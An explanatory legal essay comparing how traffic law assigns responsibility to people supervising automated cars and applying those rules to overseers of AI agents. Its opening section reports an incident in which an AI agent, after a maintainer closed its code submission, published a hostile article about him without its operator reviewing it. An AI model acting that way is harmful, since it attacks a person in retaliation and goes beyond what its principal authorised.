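# When a human overseer stops legally counting as the operator of an AI agent

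## What makes someone a driver or an operator in law

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions for someone, such as buying goods, sending emails or running code, without step-by-step instructions. If a person starts an agent and looks away, and the agent then harms a stranger, who was operating it? A similar question arises in road traffic law, because some cars now drive themselves while a person sits behind the wheel. Germany, the United Kingdom and several US states have answered it in different ways.

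In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, closed the request because the project requires a human to be responsible for any new code and to show that they understand it. The agent then published an angry post about Shambaugh. His account appears in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

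The person behind the agent later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's follow-up, preserved in the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), this person had told the agent to look for bugs, keep a blog and answer comments itself ("you respond, dont ask me"). The person reportedly had not read the attack before it was published and left the agent running for six days afterwards. Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh put 75% on the agent having acted alone, 20% on the person having directed or approved the attack, and 5% on there having been no agent. Shambaugh and the anonymous person both use "operator" for the person behind the agent, which is reasonable in everyday English, but the word's legal meaning depends on the statute.

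### One word, many statutes

The law imposes duties on people it classes as drivers or operators. A driver, unlike a passenger, must pay attention, hold a licence and stay sober. Legislatures use these terms in different statutes to address different concerns, so the same person can be an operator under one statute but not under another.

New York's traffic code defines a driver as anyone who operates, drives or has actual physical control of a vehicle, and it gives "operator" the same meaning (New York State Senate, *Section 113 Driver*, 2014). Other states distinguish the two terms. In a case about someone with a revoked licence, the Georgia Court of Appeals (1992) approved a jury instruction that a person can operate a car without driving it.

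Courts disagree most sharply about drunk people asleep in parked cars. Missouri's Supreme Court held in *Steven R. Cox v. Director of Revenue* (2003) that a man in the driver's seat with the key in the ignition and the motor running was operating the car, whether or not he was asleep, because he had caused it to function. The state could therefore suspend his licence. Michigan's statute defined an operator as someone in "actual physical control", and in *People v. Pomeroy* (1984) the court declined to apply it to people asleep in motionless cars. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes, since Missouri's legislature had removed the physical control requirement in 1996. According to *How Is Driving Under the Influence (DUI) Defined*, most states reach the same result as Missouri, while a few, including California, require proof of actual driving.

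Rathbun's operator would probably count as operating the agent under Missouri's test, having started it and left it running. A test of physical control is harder to apply. However, the Michigan judges said that a sleeper in a moving car might well have been operating it, and an agent that is publishing blog posts seems more like a moving car than a parked one.

Some legislatures have redefined "driver" to account for automation. The Nevada Legislature's *NRS 484A.080* counts whoever engages the automated system of an autonomous vehicle as a driver. If the vehicle is fully autonomous, though, a natural person who engages the system is the driver only if that person also owns the vehicle.

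### What the Vienna Convention asks of a driver

The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) underlies many national traffic codes, and its parties must keep their rules of the road in line with it. The United Nations lists 91 parties, which do not include the United States.

The Convention defines a driver, almost circularly, as any person who drives a motor vehicle or other vehicle, or who guides cattle or other animals on a road. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. The driver must be physically and mentally fit, have the knowledge and skill to drive, be able to control the vehicle at all times, and keep any activity other than driving to a minimum. The article also requires national law to ban drivers from using a hand-held phone while the vehicle is moving.

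Lawyers disagreed about whether a self-driving car could comply with treaties that require a driver. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (Smith, 2020) sets out the competing readings. Under the strictest, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so at least some automated driving would have no driver.

The parties dealt with the problem through two amendments. The first, in force since March 2016, let drivers hand driving tasks to a system that meets UN vehicle regulations or that the driver can override or switch off, as Bodyshop Magazine's *Automated driving rules change* (2016) reported. It still required a driver. The second added Article 34bis, in force since July 2022. Under the wording printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), the requirement of a driver is treated as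 satisfied while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international instrument, and domestic legislation on its operation. This applies only in the territory of the state where that domestic law applies.

The same amendment defined an automated driving system as a vehicle system of hardware and software that exercises "dynamic control" on a sustained basis, according to the consolidated text on Overheid.nl (2022), a Dutch government site. Dynamic control covers all the real-time work of moving the vehicle, including steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to events and planning manoeuvres. A system that steers while a human watches the road therefore doesn't meet the definition.

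The glossary *Automated Driving Roles* points out that Article 34bis does not turn the machine into a driver. The UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* explains that each country may set its own requirements so that someone or something still fulfils the duties a driver would normally have. On this reading, the treaty releases the human from those duties on the understanding that national law will reassign them, but it does not specify who or what must take them on.

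In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *Automated Driving Roles* notes that one of the new texts reserves the word "driver" for a human who performs at least part of the driving.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

Engineers use a separate scale of driving automation, from 0 to 5, published by the standards body SAE International. Its public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), classifies the person in the seat as driving at Levels 0 to 2, even with their feet off the pedals, and as not driving at Levels 3 to 5, even in the driver's seat.

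Legal argument mostly concerns the middle of the scale. The research service of the German parliament describes it by what the person has to do, in the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026):

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the person must watch the system and the road constantly and be ready to step in at any moment.
- At Level 3 the person may stop watching. When the system reaches one of its limits it signals the person to take over, usually with a few seconds' notice.
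- At Level 4 the system recognises all its own limits and can always bring the car to a safe state, for instance by stopping at the roadside. Some Level 4 vehicles have no way for an occupant to take over, so everyone aboard is a passenger.

The last two are easy to confuse because a Level 4 car may also hand back control. *Driving Automation Definitions* separates them by the reason for the handover. A person in a Level 3 car must respond to keep the journey safe, and ignoring the prompt may kill someone. In a Level 4 car, the person need only respond to reach the destination, and ignoring the prompt leaves them stranded.

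The levels apply to whichever feature is switched on, and only within its operating limits, the places and conditions for which the developer designed it. A feature's level depends on its design, not on how the driver behaves, so a driver who stops paying attention does not turn a Level 2 feature into a Level 3 one. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who still counts as the driver despite neglecting to watch the road while adaptive cruise control is on.

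The engineers' labels do not bind a court. Under Germany's statute, for example, the person in a Level 3 car is still the driver, even though they are allowed to look away. The legal label therefore differs from the engineers' label at the level people argue about most.

### One crash, several people who answer for it

Identifying the driver or operator does not decide who pays compensation or who goes to prison. In an invented example set in Germany, Lena borrows a car from Jonas, who is its keeper, meaning he runs it for his own account and controls its use. On the motorway she engages a Level 3 system and starts answering emails. The system signals her to take over, but she reacts too late. A software fault also delays the braking, and the car injures a motorcyclist.

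| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | Who may answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of the keeper | The car's operation caused the harm; fault is irrelevant | Jonas |
| Negligence | A person failed to take the care the law requires | Lena |
| Product liability | The product had a defect in design, manufacture or instructions | The manufacturer |
| Criminal liability | The prosecution proves that the accused committed an offence | Lena, if her lapse amounts to a crime |
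| Regulatory penalties | Someone broke a traffic rule or a condition of an approval | Lena for a fine, the manufacturer for its approval |

The motorcyclist can pursue the civil claims at the same time. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, Jonas can avoid liability only by proving force majeure, and a failure of the car's automation does not normally count as that. German law presumes that Lena was at fault unless she shows that she took proper care. The motorcyclist can instead claim directly from the car's insurer. The insurer may then claim against the manufacturer, but such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and the data are hard to get.

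A German court could therefore find Lena blameless and the motorcyclist would still receive compensation, which makes it much easier to excuse a driver. Shambaugh had no such protection, because MJ Rathbun had no registered keeper or compulsory insurer, and the one person who might have been held responsible for it was anonymous.

Criminal and regulatory responsibility can shift separately from civil responsibility. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, whose full authorisation regime has not yet begun, a "user-in-charge" will be protected, with exceptions, from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead and, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, can incur civil sanctions or lose its authorisation. Texas law names the engaged driving system as the operator, but because the system cannot pay a fine, the traffic citation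 generally goes to the vehicle's owner or to the business that holds the permit.

### Three people who may oversee an AI agent

An AI agent's "overseer" is anyone who watches, approves or can interrupt what it does, whether or not the law treats that person as its operator. The term covers at least three quite different kinds of people.

A consumer starts an agent for private purposes, as Rathbun's operator did. This person usually chooses the agent, sets its instructions, benefits from its work and does any monitoring, and so holds both Lena's position and Jonas's.

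An employee may be assigned to monitor an agent that someone else chose. The employer decides what the agent can access, how fast it works and how many agents each person must monitor. The employee may be able to do little more than stop the agent. Calling this employee the operator would impose the operator's duties on someone with very little control over the risk.

The company that runs the agent does have that say, along with the revenue and usually the money to pay for damage. But a company cannot watch an agent itself, as a driver watches a road. It can only arrange for people or software to do so, and its failures lie in how it arranges this, such as giving one employee too many agents to follow.

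With cars, it is also settled what the person in the seat is supposed to do. *Driving Automation Definitions* describes a feature's level and operating limits as a promise from its developer to the public. No one seems to have made that promise for MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, and its operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator decided that nobody needed to check the agent's posts. If that decision were enough to end an operator's duties, people could excuse themselves from watching simply by not watching, which SAE's example of the inattentive driver rules out.

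## Supervising drivers held responsible for automated cars: four cases

Milton Packin, Rafaela Vasquez, Kevin Aziz Riad and George McGee each sat behind the wheel of a car in the United States while a device did some or all of the driving. Each was supposed to supervise the device and failed to do so properly. All four faced the question of whether they were still responsible for the car. An appeal court ruled on Packin's case, Vasquez and Aziz Riad took plea bargains, and McGee's crash led to a jury verdict that is now on appeal.

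### State v. Packin: speeding on cruise control

In the late 1960s a New Jersey court convicted Packin of driving 69 miles per hour in a 50 zone. Packin blamed the car's cruise control, which holds a set speed until the driver brakes or switches it off. He testified that he had it repaired early that morning, set it at 50 and did not look at the speedometer again. He said that the car "took off" and that he was stopping, or had already stopped, when a state trooper flagged him down.

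Packin argued that he had not been driving the car, and that if he had, setting the dial at 50 proved he meant to obey the limit. In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, rejected both arguments. It held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still "driving" it, and is just as responsible if the device fails to do something the law requires of the motorist. The court reasoned that public safety would suffer if drivers could shed their duties by delegating them to a machine. Packin's intentions didn't matter because the state did not have to prove that he meant to speed.

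Packin also relied on a Minnesota case, *State v. Kremer* (1962), about a driver who went through a flashing signal after his brakes failed. The New Jersey judges thought that case was different because Kremer's brakes had failed without warning and through no negligence of his, so he had no chance to correct the problem, whereas Packin "had but to touch the brake" to slow the car.

*Packin* establishes that a driver remains responsible for a task he delegates to a device. How the case applies to more capable machines is less clear, because Packin could override the cruise control with one foot, and the judges did not say what they would have decided if he couldn't. He was also easy to identify as the driver, since cruise control managed the speed while he steered and watched the road.

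### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own automated driving system, designed to do all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance. Vasquez, an Uber employee, was alone in the driver's seat.

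The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what Uber expected of Vasquez. She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. Uber was developing a car that would need no driver, but during development its test operators had much the same task as a Level 2 driver.

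The car's data and cameras allowed the NTSB to reconstruct the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve onto a straight road | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
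| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph an instant later | Starts to steer left |

The system kept reclassifying Herzberg, from vehicle to bicycle to "other", and each change erased the movement history it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

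Vasquez's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She was not watching the road in any of these accounts. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

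Uber had also removed safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. It disabled the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone ban in under a year and dismissed nine.

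The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. These safety findings do not assign legal fault, and federal law bars parties from using NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez very differently. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the file to another county. The prosecutor there, Polk (2019), concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night".

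In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The county attorney, Allister Adel, said that a driver who gets behind the wheel has a responsibility to "control and operate that vehicle safely", KTAR reported. *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, by Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back. The case ended in July 2023, when she pleaded guilty to endangerment and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was a felony, but a court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

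At the sentencing, NHPR reported, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame, saying that once the company had left her alone in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". He asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

Because of the plea, no court had to decide whether Vasquez was "driving" under Arizona law while Uber's system controlled the car, and no jury considered what a reasonable person in her seat would have done. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article published by the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone could have been expected to respond instantly. That is a fair objection to relying on the alert, which sounded a fifth of a second before impact, but the NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds assumes only that the operator was looking at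 the road, as her job required.

### The Gardena crash

Early on December 29, 2019, Aziz Riad, a driver for a limousine service, was at the wheel of a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead while the driver supervises. Where the freeway turns into an ordinary street in Gardena, a suburb of Los Angeles, the Tesla continued at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

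Prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. These were apparently the first felony charges in the United States over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system. Krisher and Dazio (2022) of the Associated Press reported that the charging documents did not mention Autopilot. Prosecutors did not need to mention it, because a driver who goes through a red light at 74 mph can face charges whether or not an automated system is holding the speed.

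Courthouse News' *Judge orders trial in Tesla autopilot manslaughter case* describes a Tesla engineer's testimony at the preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The engineer, who had examined the car's data, said Aziz Riad had switched on Autopilot about 20 minutes before the crash and nothing indicated that he braked or steered before hitting the Civic. According to Fox Business' *Tesla driver operating car on autopilot in deadly crash ordered to stand*, the data showed no braking for six minutes.

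The engineer also testified that Aziz Riad's hands had been on the wheel, so the car had not warned him. Autopilot's warnings depended on whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, which is a poor measure of attention. Aziz Riad had satisfied the car's check, but the prosecutor did not accept that as an excuse. She told the court, "it is incumbent upon you to pay attention". His lawyer called no witnesses and argued that speeding on a city street was not gross negligence, and that without the crash Aziz Riad would have received a ticket. The judge sent the case to trial.

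Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, accepting the convictions without admitting guilt, so there was no trial. He had faced more than seven years in prison. He was sentenced to two years of probation, with conditions that included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. A court later ordered him to pay just over $23,000 in restitution. The same day, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix a defective system meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, as Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reported.

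The victims' families sued both Aziz Riad and Tesla. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, said Tesla's engineers arguably should know that people will come to trust such systems too much (The Star, *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up*, 2023). Tesla settled (CarSifu, *Tesla settles two 2019 California autopilot crash lawsuits*), so no jury considered the argument in this case.

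### Benavides v. Tesla: dividing the fault

A Florida jury did consider Tesla's share of the blame for another crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing nearby, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*

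McGee had the same task as Aziz Riad. According to Cases of Note (2025), he told the court that he had expected Autopilot to help him if he made a mistake. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible and that he had accepted this from the first day. The plaintiffs relied partly on data from the car. MarketBeat reported that Tesla had repeatedly denied having this data until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it.

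In August 2025 the jury found that Tesla had sold a car with a defect that was a legal cause of the harm. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the compensation as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owes only its own third of that $129 million, or about $42.6 million, but the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The judgment against Tesla is therefore roughly $243 million, nearly twice the victims' entire compensation.

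Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and the court had apparently not ruled as of early December 2026.

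Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Chamber's coalition argues that the verdict would impose a duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, objects mainly to the punitive damages and points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

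The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to an Electrek report reposted by the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million if the court based it on Tesla's share of the compensation, but would not change them if the court based it on the full $129 million.

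These arguments all concern what Tesla should pay, and none would help McGee. Even if Tesla wins outright, that would not mean a driver using Autopilot may reach for a phone.

### A duty to watch, even when a company is at fault

The four cases support the rule that while a person's task is to watch an automated system, failing to watch is that person's own breach, even if a company is also at fault. Prosecutors charged Vasquez despite Uber's decisions, and McGee bore two-thirds of the responsibility even though Tesla's car had a defect.

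The rule has weaker support in precedent than this consistency suggests. *Packin* is a reasoned decision by an appeal court, but it binds only lower courts in New Jersey and concerns a speeding offence that requires no carelessness. The pleas by Vasquez and Aziz Riad set no precedent. They show what prosecutors would charge and what defendants would accept, perhaps because a trial was too risky. The jury's percentages in *Benavides* bind only the parties. A decision from the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight, although Florida's courts could still read Florida law differently. Settlements keep other cases from producing any ruling. In September 2026, for example, Tesla settled a suit over the death of a driver whose car hit a parked fire truck while on Autopilot (Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

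In all four cases, the person apparently had time to prevent what happened if they had been paying attention. None of the cases involves someone who watched carefully and still could not react in time. The reasoning about Kremer's brakes might favour such a driver. The cases also don't include a driver whom the law allowed to look away, as German law now does with Level 3 systems.

*Packin* is a good answer to anyone who says of an AI agent, "the agent did it, not me". Even if MJ Rathbun's operator had no part in the attack on Shambaugh, they could have switched the agent off at any point in the next six days, much as Packin could have touched the brake. The analogy is weaker on the duty to watch, because Packin had to obey a speed limit and Vasquez's job was to monitor the car, whereas nobody seems to have given Rathbun's operator the task of checking what the agent wrote.

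### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish objects in general to holding the nearest human responsible. She argues that a person working with a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the person had very little control over the system.

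The Tempe case fits this description best of the four. Uber chose the software, disabled the Volvo's emergency braking, stopped putting a second employee in the car and failed to check the footage. Vasquez made none of these decisions, but she was the only one charged with a crime. The objection doesn't depend on her being blameless. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people tend to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Experiments have found the same tendency. A company can predict a typical lapse, and Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones. Punishing one operator does little to change the arrangement that made such lapses likely.

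*Benavides* is the best reply to Elish because it shows that a court can hold the driver to the duty to watch and still hold the manufacturer liable for its share of the fault. Tesla tried to put all the blame on McGee, and the jury refused. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that this "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries. If so, the rule about inattention need not make the driver a crumple zone for the manufacturer's share of the fault.

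The reply is convincing for compensation but much less so for punishment. Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family and Tesla settled over Gardena, so both companies were already exposed to civil claims. In Tempe and Gardena, only the person in the seat faced criminal consequences. A criminal court cannot divide fault 67% to 33%. It can convict a company as well as an individual, but only if a prosecutor charges the company, and Polk found no basis for charging Uber.

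McGee is also easier to blame than Vasquez. He was driving his own car and chose to use Autopilot on that road, while Vasquez worked under conditions that her employer set and could change. An employee whose company tells them to supervise a dozen AI agents at once would be in a similar position to Vasquez. A civil jury dividing the fault in such a case might well assign more than a third of it to the company. Vasquez's lawyer could raise Uber's conduct only to argue for a lighter sentence, and the judge still gave her three years of supervised probation.

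## Germany's Level 3 law: a driver who may look away

Vasquez, Aziz Riad and McGee each had a duty to watch the road. Germany's Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG) lets the driver of a Level 3 car attend to something else while the car drives, under sections 1a and 1b, which took effect on 21 June 2017. Until shortly before then, according to a research paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, Level 3 driving was unlawful or at best legally doubtful.

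The Act still treats this person as the driver. It reduces their duties only if the car meets certain conditions.

### Six things the car must be able to do

Under section 1a, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages set it out, the automated system must be able to:

1. steer, accelerate and brake
2. obey the traffic rules
3. let the driver override it or switch it off at any time
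4. recognise when the driver needs to take over
5. tell the driver so, by sight, sound, touch or some other perceptible signal, with enough time in reserve
6. point out any use that goes against the system description.

The fourth and fifth abilities make it reasonable to let the driver stop watching. With a Level 2 system, the human has to notice when the machine can't handle a situation. Uber's test car in Tempe could steer and brake, but it sounded its alert a fifth of a second before it hit Herzberg.

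The manufacturer must also make a binding declaration that the car meets these requirements. However well the function performs on the road, it must either comply with international technical rules that apply in Germany or hold a European type approval. The driver must also use it as intended, so a system built for motorways gives no legal protection on a country road. The federal government's evaluation of the law, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), adds that a driver who looks away while using a mere assistance system may still be negligent.

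### Fewer duties, same title

Section 1a(4), in the text published in Haufe's *§§ 1*, provides that whoever activates such a function and uses it to control the vehicle is a driver, even while not steering by hand. The government defended this rule in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017), which contains its replies to objections from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. It wanted to make clear that these cars still need a driver, unlike autonomous ones. (For Level 4 cars, German law has since replaced the driver with a "technical supervisor" outside the vehicle.)

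Section 1b then says what this driver has to do. They may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay in either of two situations:

- The system asks them to.
- They recognise, or obvious circumstances mean they must recognise, that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer exist.

"Without delay" is an established term in German law that means without culpable hesitation. The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds, and according to the German federal government's evaluation, whether a driver has met these conditions depends on the individual case.

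Under German law, a person can therefore be the driver without having to watch. *Packin* did not separate the two, since cruise control left Packin with most of the driving anyway. How much the German driver's remaining duties demand when something goes wrong is what matters in practice.

### A warning the driver misses

Lena, who borrowed Jonas's car in the earlier example, is answering emails on the motorway at 60 km/h. She doesn't notice when the car issues a transition demand, a warning that she must take control within a set time.

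What the car does next depends on UN Regulation 157, the international technical standard for automated lane keeping, in force since January 2021. Japan and Germany led the work on its minimum requirements, partly with section 1a in mind. The original version covered passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The Bundesregierung summarises the sequence:

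| Time after the demand begins | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving and shuts off any built-in screen the driver is using for other activities |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a safe stop, with hazard lights on and braking that is normally no harder than 4 m/s² |
| Standstill | Switches the system off and stays put until the driver acts |

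After a severe fault, the car may begin the safe stop at once. Otherwise, if Lena's car holds its speed, it travels about 167 metres in the ten seconds and another 35 while braking, staying in its lane throughout. A car stopped in a motorway lane endangers anyone approaching from behind, so a missed warning can lead to an injury even if the car does everything the regulation requires.

The ten-second minimum applies to the car, so it does not entitle Lena to finish her email. The regulation leaves national rules on drivers' behaviour untouched, and section 1b still requires her to respond without culpable hesitation. A driver who takes over after nine seconds avoids the safe stop, but a court may still find that response too slow. Ten seconds is realistic, at the top of the five to ten seconds that one simulator study recommended.

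Whether Lena broke the law by missing the warning depends on why she missed it. If she was asleep, or wearing headphones that drowned out the signal, she was not ready to perceive it. If the car showed only a small light while she was looking at her phone, she has a better defence. The Bundesrat had asked for visual, audible and tactile warnings together, because a distracted driver can miss a single signal. The federal government refused, leaving the minimum requirements to international rules and the detailed design to manufacturers.

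The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver. Leaving the seat for more than a second, or unfastening the seat belt, triggers a transition demand. The car must also check for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it doesn't detect them within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if nothing changes within another 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. Nearly a minute could therefore pass between a driver falling asleep and the start of a safe stop. This is still a better check than the one in Aziz Riad's Tesla, which required only hands on the wheel.

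Under section 1a(4), Lena is still the driver while she answers her emails. She would not be under one of the broader UN texts adopted in June 2026, which defines a driver as someone who does at least some of the driving. The German rule is a choice about whom to hold responsible, not something that follows from the engineering.

### A hazard with no warning

Now suppose that heavy snow starts to fall, the manual rules out using the system in snow, and the car gives no warning. Lena must take over anyway if the change is obvious. But obvious to whom? The Bundesrat pointed out in 2017 that the answer depends on how closely a driver has to pay attention, and gave three possibilities:

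- If drivers must monitor everything, even a speed sign that the system has missed is obvious.
- If they must monitor some of the time, sudden snowfall is obvious.
- If they may turn away completely, nothing is obvious until, say, every warning light in the car is flashing.

The Act as passed seems to fall between the second and third. A driver who is allowed to read emails cannot be expected to spot every speed sign, but should probably notice a snowstorm because he must also stay ready to perceive things.

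A ladder lying in the lane is a harder case. If the weather is fine, the road is a motorway and the car has not issued a takeover request, neither of the two situations in section 1b applies. The Bundesrat also noticed this gap and suggested a further duty to take over when the driver recognises, or must recognise, that this is necessary to avert an immediate danger. The Bundesregierung replied only that it planned to spell out drivers' duties more fully, and the Act still lists the same two situations.

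Regulation 157 gives this job to the car. The system must detect the risk of a collision and brake, or swerve within its lane. Where the regulation sets no specific test, the system must reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. If Lena is reading when the car hits the ladder, she has probably breached no duty. If she looked up, saw the ladder with four seconds to spare and went back to her email, section 1b read literally would still not require her to brake, but a court would be very unlikely to decide that she had taken proper care.

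Under these rules, Vasquez could lawfully have looked down at the console in an approved Level 3 car used as intended, and any inquiry would have had to start with the car's failure to brake. But Regulation 157 would not have allowed the systems it covers on that road in Tempe, because people could walk there.

### Who pays, and what the car records

The injured motorcyclist's position is much the same either way. Jonas, as keeper, is strictly liable under section 7 whether Lena missed a warning or the car never gave one, and Lena is presumed to have been at fault under section 18. The 2017 reform also doubled the cap on damages for harm caused by automated driving, to €10 million for personal injury, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

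The Bundesrat had opposed the higher cap, arguing that a victim's injuries are the same whether a drunk driver or a faulty system caused them, and that higher caps would raise insurance premiums. The government kept the increase to protect victims.

To rebut the presumption, Lena needs evidence of what happened inside the car. Section 63a requires the car to record its position, when and for how long the system was driving, and any demands to take over. If the record shows that she didn't respond to a demand for twelve seconds, the presumption would be hard to rebut. If it shows that the system was driving on a suitable road and never demanded that she take over, it supports her. The police can also use the data to check a speeding driver's claim that the system was in control.

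The government's original draft was much weaker. It required a record of who was in control, whether the system had prompted the driver to take over and whether a fault had occurred, but did not expressly require the time or place. The Bundesrat objected that nobody could then work out how quickly the driver had reacted, or whether the car had been on a road where the function was allowed. The government rejected additional data on privacy grounds, but the Act now covers both time and location. The government did accept another of the Bundesrat's objections, that the draft set a maximum storage period but no minimum, so a driver could have deleted the data straight after the journey.

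A record of this kind can show that the car gave no warning, but even a complete one cannot show whether a ladder was visible through the windscreen or whether Lena saw it.

### Did the law shift the risk onto drivers?

These criticisms were part of a broader objection to the bill. On 10 March 2017 the Bundesrat called for a fundamental revision, saying that the bill shifted much of the technology's remaining risks onto drivers. The Bundesrat had three main complaints.

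The first criticism was that drivers could not tell what the law expected of them, including whether they could use a phone. The consumer federation vzbv's *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) likewise criticised the draft for defining neither a "timely" warning nor "intended use". These criticisms had some effect. The draft of section 1b had listed only duties, and the government said it would consider adding a paragraph on what drivers may do. The Act now opens section 1b with the right to turn away. The government also agreed to consider replacing "timely" with "sufficient time in reserve", the wording now in the Act. That wording is hardly more precise, and Regulation 157 later set an actual figure for the time.

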